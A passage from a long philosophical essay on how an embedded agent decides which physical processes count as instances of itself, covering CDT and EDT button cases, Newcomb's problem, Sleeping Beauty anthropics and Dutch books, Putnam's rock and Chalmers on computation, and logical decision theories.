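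Suppose an EDT agent's act is perfectly correlated with the other agent's, so that one presses if and only if the other does. Pressing is then worth 1 − 50 = −49 and not pressing is worth 0, so she refuses whatever q is. With a weak enough correlation, she might press. If she were certain of being agent 1, she would press as long as doing so raised her probability that agent 2 presses by less than 1/50.

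In One Button Per World, the two agents are in separate worlds, only one of which is actual. The worlds have equal priors. The button in world 1 adds 1, and the button in world 2 subtracts 50. The agent in world 1 is an instance of the chooser, and q is now the probability that the agent in world 2 is one too.

If the agent in world 2 is not an instance of her, world 2 contains nobody making her observations, and she rules it out just as she would in the five-world example. Her observations therefore have a likelihood of 1 in world 1 and q in world 2, and world 2 has a posterior of

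(1/2 × q) / (1/2 + 1/2 × q) = q/(1 + q)

Pressing is worth 1/(1 + q) − 50q/(1 + q), which is positive only if q is below 1/50. This holds for both theories, since neither world contains a second agent. For EDT, this also requires that pressing be equally likely in both worlds, so that her act is no evidence about which world is actual.

| | Value of pressing if q = 0 | Value of pressing if q = 1 | Presses if |
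|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | 1 | −24.5 | q < 2/51 |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49 | −49 | never |
| One Button Per World, either theory | 1 | −24.5 | q < 1/50 |

Two people could therefore have the same priors and values, agree about the physics of both worlds, and still make opposite choices in One Button Per World because one sets q at 1% and the other at 3%. Nothing they could observe in their rooms would settle the disagreement, and it is doubtful whether q has a correct value.

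### Why CDT is more exposed

The CDT agent's answer to One Button Per Agent depends on q because she can influence agent 2's button only by being agent 2. Her own pressing may be strong evidence that agent 2 presses, but she ignores this evidence. An EDT agent takes account of anything whose acts correlate with hers, whether it is an instance of her, a sister with similar habits or a machine running a different program. Oesterheld concludes that CDT depends more than EDT on judgements about what counts as the agent.

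EDT still depends on them. In One Button Per World, the EDT agent relies on q as much as the CDT agent does, and even in One Button Per Agent she has to identify her own act.

### The simulation view of Newcomb's problem

One Button Per Agent has nearly the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent to make its prediction. Taking both boxes is like pressing the button. It gains $1,000 if the chooser is the real agent, but it costs the real agent $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation, because the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty.

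*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that a CDT agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated should take one box. Her expected gain over taking both is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out that this doesn't require backward causation, because a simulated choice happens before the predictor fills the box.

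We can also let q be the probability that the process inside the predictor counts as an instance of her. If she splits her credence as before, she should take both boxes only if q is below 2/1001, or about 0.2%. CDT's best-known advice, to take both boxes, therefore applies only if the agent is nearly certain that nothing inside the predictor is an instance of her.

At least two people thought of this view independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior" in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (November 2005). He imagines someone in front of the boxes who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in three names from that memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Since a choice can depend on any memory in this way, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has to simulate the whole person, who then can't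 tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

Neal (2006) mentions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* having written a paper on the same idea some twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Neal's version requires the simulation to be conscious, which follows if how something functions makes it a mind. The simulation must also care about the real person, or about a charity that will get the money, because a selfish simulation gains nothing from filling the box. Neal adds that the argument from the informed friend then fails. If the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who understood the situation would tell her to take one box.

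The weak point is the claim that accurate prediction requires simulation. One commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to predict one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. The commenter also noted that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether someone had read it and agreed. Aaronson replied to the first objection that people can base the choice on whatever they like. But most people won't base it on something as arbitrary as a count of letters, and a predictor who is right 75% of the time may need only a short questionnaire.

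Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates her. If what counts as her depends only on behavior or function, then anything certain to match her choice might count as an exact copy. A CDT agent who accepts this will take one box, as an EDT agent does, but only by broadening the idea of an instance to cover whatever matches her choice. If she rejects it, she will treat two equally accurate predictors differently because only one runs a simulation.

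### Counting instances

So far, an agent with two instances in a world has split her credence between them. Whether having more instances makes a world more probable is a separate question, and *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out the two most popular answers.

Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer gives each world she could be in the probability an outsider would give it. She then reasons as if she were a random observer in that world from her reference class, roughly the observers she might have been. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random observer from among all those who might exist, given what she knows.

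The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty falls asleep on Sunday, wakes on Monday, and wakes again on Tuesday if a fair coin lands tails. She can't tell which day it is.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers, who give heads a probability of 1/2, argue that waking should not change Beauty's mind about the coin, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up. Thirders, who give heads a probability of 1/3, reply that if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

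Each view has an awkward consequence. If Beauty starts with the self-sampling credences and conditionalises on learning that it is Monday, her probability of heads rises to 2/3, even if the experimenters don't toss the coin until Monday night. A thirder who learns that it is Monday reaches a sensible 1/2, but only because she lowered her probability to 1/3 on waking, a change she could foresee on Sunday.

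The same choice affects One Button Per Agent. The threshold of 2/51 came from giving agent 2 a probability of q/2, as self-sampling does. If the chooser treats rival bridge rules as she would treat rival worlds and uses self-indication, she weighs three possibilities: she is agent 1 and agent 2 doesn't count (weight 1 − q), she is agent 1 and agent 2 does count (weight q), or she is agent 2 (weight q). Her probability of being agent 2 is then q/(1 + q), and a CDT agent should press only if q is below 1/50. At q = 3%, she presses under self-sampling and refuses under self-indication.

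### Betting on the coin

One way to choose between halfers and thirders is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock found against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she loses 5 however the coin lands. On heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice.

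Whether Beauty accepts the waking bet depends on her decision theory as well as her credences. An EDT agent assumes she makes the same choice at both wakings on tails, so she expects to lose 20 in that case if she accepts, while a CDT agent counts only the present bet.

| | Value of the waking bet under CDT | Value of the waking bet under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 |
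| Thirder | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 ≈ −3.3 | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 20 = −10 |

Only the halfer who follows CDT is willing to take the bet, and a tiny improvement in its terms would make her eager to. Briggs generalised this result by proving that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books of this kind. Let N(w) be the number of times Beauty wakes in world w, X(w) what one bet pays there, and P(w) the probability an outsider would give w. Both kinds of agent accept a bet exactly when

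Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0, summing over worlds w

N(w) enters the thirder's calculation through her credences, since she thinks a world more probable the more often she wakes in it. The evidential halfer includes it in the payoffs instead, multiplying what the bet pays by the number of times she makes it.

An agent who does both counts N(w) twice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Before the experiment, the expected payoff is 2.5 for always choosing Left and 2 for always choosing Right. A thirder who follows EDT values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right.

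These results don't settle the dispute about credences, because they depend on the choice of decision theory. Halfers can blame CDT for Hitchcock's Dutch book, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books does not show that she is irrational.

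### Predictors and imperfect copies

Briggs's pairing also matters for the simulation view. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who fills the box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. The predictor could do this by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, which matches the number of times Beauty wakes. Halfers assign probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and thirders assign 1/3.

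With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent takes one box on either view. If the transparent box holds, say, $400,000, the two views lead to different choices. In advance, the policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and that of taking both is worth $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT calculates the advantage of taking one box as 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, so she takes one box, which is also the better policy in advance. A halfer who follows CDT calculates it as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, or −$50,000, so she takes both.

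Cooper and colleagues examine how far this approach extends to cases where the other party isn't an exact copy. In one case, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

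The formula happens to describe someone who simulates Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 does what most of the simulations do and otherwise does the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she had seven instances, three for each of Theodora's two decisions and one for herself, with a probability of 1/7 of being each one. The best policy to choose in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. If she expects to follow it, CDT gives her no reason to deviate. But the same is true of always defecting, and even of cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the worst policy available.

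Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy passes this test in a wide range of problems, but they also describe discontinuous cases in which no reasonable beliefs about location always make CDT compatible with that policy. In Dorothea's case, the same policies would pass if she supposed that Theodora also runs a fourth simulation and ignores it, so the number of instances doesn't have to be seven. The instances here are a way of representing how Theodora's choice depends on Dorothea's, and Dorothea must know that dependence before she can decide how many instances there are.

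### Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer shows that if her information can differ between wakings, an EDT agent can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of the first waking, and sees only the colour of her room. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

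Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin landed opposite. If she accepts everything, she loses 2 in every case:

| | Second coin grey | Second coin opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

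The first bet has a positive expected value, so everyone accepts it. If she then wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain: Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, and Tuesday after black. Halfers and thirders agree about this because she wakes in a white room exactly once in each possibility. The chance that the second coin landed opposite is therefore 2/3. A CDT agent values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An EDT agent reasons that she would do the same in a black room, since the two situations are symmetrical, so she values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, for the same reason, so she is certain to lose money overall.

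Conitzer diagnoses her mistake as a kind of selection bias. Seeing a white room rules out the world with only black and grey rooms, which is the only world where she loses money by accepting in a black room. So she counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the losses.

An EDT agent could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The experimenters could also scan Beauty's brain beforehand and tell her that the room's colour doesn't influence her decisions.

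The argument doesn't require memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms, and the bets work the same way. But the agent's act must be evidence about other decisions like it, so the argument doesn't seem to apply where the act is evidence about something else, such as a parasite. It also doesn't apply to an evidential agent who can choose a whole policy before the experiment. At that point, always accepting the waking bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so she would refuse it.

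An embedded agent using EDT already has to find the processes that share her present observation. In this case, she also has to know which processes would decide as she does, and these may include some that see a different colour.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong tries to find the right decision without first settling how probable heads is. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total profit of all her wakings, she would want on Sunday to buy whenever

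1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

is positive, which means at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average profit per waking, the 2 disappears, the total becomes 1/2 − x, and she should pay at most £1/2. She acts like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second. Armstrong finds a similar split among selfish agents, depending on whether they identify with a particular body or with anyone who has the right psychology.

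This reasoning relies on Beauty's instances being identical and so certain to decide alike. To cover agents who differ, Armstrong introduces linkings, which restrict the combinations of decisions that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because both agents would respond to it by defecting. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outsider would give to each world.

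Suppose each waking agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, and the coupon is worth 5p more to her if she does. The agents are then no longer identical, but they can still count on making the same decision when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above £2/3.

In Armstrong's theory, Beauty doesn't need a credence about the coin, but her calculation still uses the number of times she wakes on tails, which is 2. Armstrong explicitly assumes that the copies are identical. Linkings relax that assumption, but they hold between agents, so someone must already have identified the agents and their decisions.

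### Dr Evil and the list of instances

The equal split between instances in the same world needs its own defence, and *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* offers one. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his, down to reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

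Elga's principle is that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they differ only in which individual or time they pick out, and the individuals' states at those times are subjectively indistinguishable. It doesn't require anyone to assign a 50% chance to being a brain in a vat, because that hypothesis concerns a different world. The principle therefore supports the equal split in One Button Per Agent if agent 2 counts, but doesn't apply to One Button Per World.

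The argument for it uses a man called Al. While he sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, and he should still do so if he learns that he is Al, since the duplication doesn't depend on the coin. More controversially, he should also stick to 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together, these conditions imply that "tails and Al" is as probable as "tails and duplicate", at 45% each, and that the two heads possibilities have 5% each.

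To support the controversial step, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails, leaving the other in a coma. Elga thinks whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake in that state anyway. An opponent will say that Al remembers being Al and should conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga answers that Al can't trust this memory, since he knows that the duplicate would have it too. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that principles of this kind usually confuse not knowing the probabilities with knowing that they are equal, and that they tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical situations.

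Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with the result. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and set to be tortured if it surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could then have made thousands of its own. The fate of the Earth would depend on which side had made more instances of Dr Evil, and therefore on what counts as an instance of him.

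In Elga's story, Dr Evil learns from the message that the duplicate is in the same subjective state as he is. Suppose the message had instead contained a complete physical description of a machine in the laboratory that left open whether the machine had experiences. He would then have to assign a probability q that the machine is an instance of him, and Elga's principle would not help him find q. His probability of being the machine would be q/2 under self-sampling and q/(1 + q) under self-indication.

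The same gap appears if the experimenters in Sleeping Beauty also run a rough computer simulation of her waking whenever the coin lands tails. If the simulation counts, a thirder should lower her probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/4. She can't use bets to find out whether it counts, because she needs N(w) to decide which bets to accept. Game theorists don't face this question because they specify the instances in advance. For example, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) turns both of Briggs's pairings into equilibrium concepts for games whose definitions specify which points a player can't tell apart.

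Neal's own approach to Sleeping Beauty comes closest to doing without such a list. The agent conditions on everything she remembers, however trivial, but not on which observer she is. This removes the need for a reference class, but she still has to work out how probable each theory about the world makes it that an observer with those memories exists. A purely physical description doesn't specify which processes are observers or what they remember.

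## Whether physics settles which processes run an algorithm

The choice in One Button Per World depends on q, the probability that a certain process is an instance of the agent. Oesterheld suspects that statements of the form "this physical process implements that algorithm" are neither objectively true nor objectively false, because there seems to be no way to test them. He therefore doubts that one could find q by studying the process more closely.

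Suppose two people have a complete record of every particle in a machine but disagree about whether it runs the agent's algorithm. They will still predict the same result for every future measurement, so no measurement can show which of them is right. Bridge hypotheses are also claims about which processes run the agent's algorithm. If Oesterheld is right, the factor P(b | w) in the agent's update isn't the probability of any fact.

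### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers raised similar doubts while debating whether having a mind consists in running the right computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, such as a rock.

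In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) explains Putnam's proof before criticising it. Putnam seems to assume that a system implements an automaton if some mapping from physical states to automaton states makes the physical changes match the automaton's rule. He also argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep altering it. We can therefore divide seven minutes of the rock's history into seven non-overlapping states, s₁ to s₇. We then choose any automaton, work out the first seven states it would go through, and pair them with the rock's.

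| Minute starting | Rock | Automaton 1 | Automaton 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | W |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | R |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | P |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | W |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | R |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | P |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | W |

Automaton 1, Putnam's example, alternates between two states. State A corresponds to the rock being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and state B to its being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Whenever the rock is in an A state, it moves to a B state, and vice versa, as the rule requires. Automaton 2 could describe a very simple agent that waits (W), sees red (R) and presses a button (P). The rock also implements this automaton if we group its states differently.

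John Searle made a similar claim with a less detailed argument. He held that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor Wordstar under the right interpretation, and concluded that what something computes depends on the observer.

If these arguments were correct, the embedded agent could not learn from its observations. In Oesterheld's five-world example, two of the worlds contain no agents. But if a suitable mapping were enough for a process to run an algorithm, a world of rocks would contain an agent observing x, as would every other world with enough physical activity. The likelihood of x would then be 1 in all five worlds, and the probability of each world would stay at 1/5 after the agent observed x.

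### Counterfactual structure

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping only describes what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only if it would also move from any given state to the right next state, however it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun, passing through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map these to 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to run an alternating automaton. But a rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool instead of warming to T+1. The mapping must also cover automaton states that never came up during the run, and Putnam's construction leaves those out.

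Chalmers then shows that the argument can be patched to meet this reply. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings provide extra physical states to pair with the missing automaton states. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each follows a single track.

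Adding inputs makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it. If a system records every input it receives, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, which we can map to the state the automaton would have reached. For example, one machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second.

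Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of substates and each substate has its own rule for how it depends on the others and on the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if a separate region corresponds to each substate and the regions would interact correctly from every combination of substates. A system could meet this condition by storing records only if every region recorded the previous contents of all the regions. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, although Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that the definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

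This is a partial answer to Oesterheld. If an agent's world model is a cellular automaton, the agent can in principle change some cells, run the rules again and see whether a process still behaves as the algorithm requires. But Chalmers leaves open whether the process must behave correctly in all situations or only in most, and whether extraordinary circumstances count. A laptop at the bottom of a lake won't follow its program, so if every circumstance counted, laptops wouldn't run programs. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same data from place to place.

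Others deny that unrealised possibilities can matter. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system at least implements the trace of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a brain changes nothing that happens in the brain, but it makes some claims about what would have happened false. It is hard to believe that this would change what the person is experiencing.

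The puzzle matters most if a process must share the agent's experiences to count as an instance of it. An agent looking for processes that make its choices has a better reason to care about what would have happened in other circumstances. A process that follows the agent's policy would also respond to other observations, whereas a recording of someone pressing a button shows the same act whatever anyone observes.

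### Causes, functions and meanings

Causal accounts of computation require each physical state to cause the next. They exclude the warming rock because the sun, not the rock's earlier temperature, makes it warmer. But they don't always yield a single answer. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage.

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both low | Low |
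| Both high | High |
| Any other combination | Medium |

If high voltage means 1 and the other two levels mean 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If low voltage means 0 and the other two levels mean 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Both descriptions are right about what causes what and what would happen with other inputs.

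Oron Shagrir, in *Computation implementation cognition*, asks whether Chalmers's theory or any of its rivals can avoid this kind of simultaneous implementation. Chalmers accepts it as an objective fact that one system implements several automata, and he thinks a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs could have two minds. He suggests attributing a mind to a pair consisting of a system and an automaton. An embedded agent would still have to decide which of a brain's many automata is its own algorithm. If several descriptions of the brain qualify, the agent would also have to decide whether to count one instance or several.

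Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account requires a computing system to be a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing. Rocks are not organised to perform functions, so they don't compute. The account also explains mistakes. A broken calculator that answers 5 to "2 + 2" is failing to add, whereas on a causal account it successfully computes some other function. The mechanistic account would therefore let an agent recognise a faulty copy of itself as an instance of the same algorithm.

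The device's function could also settle whether the device above is an AND gate, for example if an engineer built it for an alarm that should sound only when two sensors both read high. But the agent's world model describes only physics and doesn't label functions. The agent would need a theory of how functions depend on physics, perhaps through a history of design or natural selection. On a historical theory, if an exact duplicate of a brain formed by chance, it would lack functions and so wouldn't compute, even though it would make the same choices as the original.

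Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* notes that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account, but defends a semantic one. On this view, laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meanings, and stomachs and hurricanes don't compute because theirs have none. Meaning might determine whether a medium voltage stands for 0 or 1. This doesn't help an agent find out which physical states amount to seeing red, because the agent would have to know what those states represent, which is very close to the bridge hypothesis it is looking for.

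Piccinini has since moved to a different account, set out in a 2024 book with Neal Anderson. It requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature shows whether it is at the first 1 or the second, and the symbol 1 does not. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, a commentary on the book, calls the departure from mechanistic explanation surprising. The three-voltage device appears to pass the new test both as an AND gate and as an OR gate, because knowing the exact voltages adds no information about the result under either reading.

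### Limits on the mapping

In Putnam's example, someone had to run the automaton first to fill in the table. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Copeland objects to such after-the-fact mappings because a genuine mapping should stay fixed while the computation generates new descriptions of the system. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that Putnam's method would let a list of consecutive integers implement any Turing machine. We would pair the machine's first step with 1, its second with 2 and so on, and the pairing would only list the steps. In *The Intention of Intention* (2021), Ramón Casares similarly objects that Putnam's proof assumes an ideal interpreter who can compute effortlessly.

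One could therefore require mappings to be simple. The encyclopedia describes Tyler Millhouse's proposal, which favours mappings where a short program can turn the physical description into the computational one. This suits an agent that already gives longer bridge hypotheses lower prior probability. Suppose a two-state automaton goes through a million steps in no discernible pattern. Listing which state goes with each moment of the rock's history takes about a million bits, so that mapping gets a weight of roughly 2^−1,000,000. If a mapping for a real computer takes 5,000 bits, it gets a weight of 2^−5,000, however long the computer runs.

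Limiting the mapping's length isn't enough if the automaton's own rules are short. A short mapping could contain those rules, use the rock's state to count the elapsed steps, and calculate what state the automaton should be in. The mapping would then do all the computing itself, so we also need to limit how much computing it may do. *Refuting Searle's wall* draws on complexity theory for this limit. In that field, a reduction translates one problem into another, and theorists usually require the translation to be easy compared with solving the problem.

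Limits on both length and work convincingly rule out the rock, but they don't set an exact boundary between processes that run an algorithm and processes that don't. Translating the electrical activity of a real brain into an algorithm would also take many bits and a lot of work. The length of a mapping depends partly on the language used to write it, and the case of Cai and the coloured tiles showed that weighting bridge bits differently can reverse which hypothesis is more probable.

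### Matching outputs

Oesterheld also considers a more pragmatic approach, in which a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. An agent would then count a process as an instance of itself to the extent that the process's output correlates with the agent's. This requires no theory of the process's inner workings, and Oesterheld thinks it goes in the right direction.

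One objection is that processes with the same output can work very differently. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half and then combines them. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, they proceed as follows:

| | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2 and 3, 1 |
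| Next | 2, 4, then 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 and 1, 3 |
| Result | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

They agree on every list, so their outputs are perfectly correlated. Oesterheld nevertheless describes them as having very different "subjective experiences". If being an instance of the agent means having the agent's experiences, a process can match the agent's output perfectly without being an instance of it.

Deciding which processes run an algorithm is much less of a problem if only choices matter. A commenter in the forum thread *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* argues that a decision theory should recognise when two decision algorithms are functionally equivalent, even if they are algorithmically dissimilar. This argument concerns what an agent's choice determines or is evidence about. But to update, an agent has to know where its observation occurs, and a process can match the agent's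 choices without observing anything similar.

Oesterheld also objects that no single number captures how two outputs depend on each other. Suppose the agent presses a button with probability 0.9. Process 1 always presses. Process 2 always does the opposite of the agent. Process 3 copies the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite. We can measure how often each process agrees with the agent, or how many bits of information its act provides about the agent's act.

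| | How often it agrees | Information about the agent's act |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 90% | 0 bits |
| Process 2 | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| Process 3 | 80% | 0.10 bits |

The two measures rank the processes in opposite orders. In One Button Per World, the agent should press only if q is below 1/50, so if it used one of these numbers as q, the choice of measure could determine whether it presses. With Process 1 in world 2, the agent would press if it measured information but not if it measured agreement.

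Oesterheld mentions that one could treat implementation as all or nothing and require perfect correlation. That avoids choosing a degree, but it could exclude a copy of the agent that differs on one input in a billion because of a faulty memory cell. Process 2 would count unless the rule required the outputs to be identical, not merely to determine each other.

Oesterheld returned to the subject in October 2017 with *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. A behaviourist identifies mental states by how something responds to its circumstances, regardless of what happens inside it. Putnam thought it absurd that computational theories of mind would reduce to behaviourism, but a behaviourist bridge rule assumes behaviourism from the start. It can treat the two sorting methods as equivalent, and likewise Chalmers's prime-tester and the machine that always outputs 0.

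Behaviour is also easier to check than experience, but applying a behaviourist rule still requires specifying which physical events are a process's inputs and outputs. Putnam acknowledged that one can't map these as freely as internal states, and that the restrictions depend on our purposes. The choice is fairly obvious for a robot with a camera and a motor, but in an unlabelled grid of cells, someone has to draw a boundary around the process before it has any behaviour to compare.

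### Whether decision theory becomes relative

Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective fact about whether an algorithm exists somewhere. A reader commenting on his original article argued that, if there isn't, the existence of agents isn't objective either, and there can be no objectively correct decision theory. The reader added that Oesterheld might accept this and regard decision theory as something we want to do.

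Oesterheld agreed that the problem implies some relativism, but argued that decision theories might not be objectively correct anyway. Probabilities are correct relative to a prior, theorems are true relative to axioms, and acts are right relative to goals. One can justify a prior by appealing to a further prior, but the chain has to end somewhere, and perhaps decision theories are also starting points.

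The reader replied that a starting point can be correct without a justification, because its correctness depends on its relationship with reality. The first example was the axiom that a statement can't be both true and false in the same way. Nobody can prove this without relying on it, but it may still describe how things are. The second was that if there are three possibilities and no reason to favour any of them, each has probability 1/3. The third was continuing to exist, which the reader considered an objective goal because everything that exists tends to go on existing.

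The first example supports the reader's general point, since the lack of a proof doesn't show that there is no fact. The other examples are weaker. Assigning 1/3 to each possibility depends on how one divides them up, and bridge rules affect that division by determining which processes the agent might be. A rock also tends to keep existing, but few people would say this gives it a goal.

The realist reply also doesn't identify a fact that would make a bridge rule correct. Chalmers offers facts about causal structure, which are objective once someone has chosen a definition of implementation. But two people who accept his definition can still disagree about which automaton must be running, and at what level of detail, for a process to count as the agent. This might be how the two people in One Button Per World came to set q at 1% and 3%. On Oesterheld's view, their difference may be like a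 difference in priors or goals, and each can be right by their own standard to press or refuse. On the realist's view, at least one of them is mistaken about q, even if neither can ever find out who.

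## Logical decision theories

In a logical decision theory, an agent treats her choice as fixing the output of the algorithm she runs. Everything that depends on that output changes with her choice, including her own actions and the behavior of anything else that runs the algorithm, such as a copy of her in another room or a predictor's model of her. These theories therefore rely on the relation between a physical process and the algorithm it runs, which Oesterheld doubts is objective.

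### Choosing for every copy

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms and both know that they reason in exactly the same way. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects because she can't affect her twin and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An agent using a logical decision theory instead asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection, so she cooperates.

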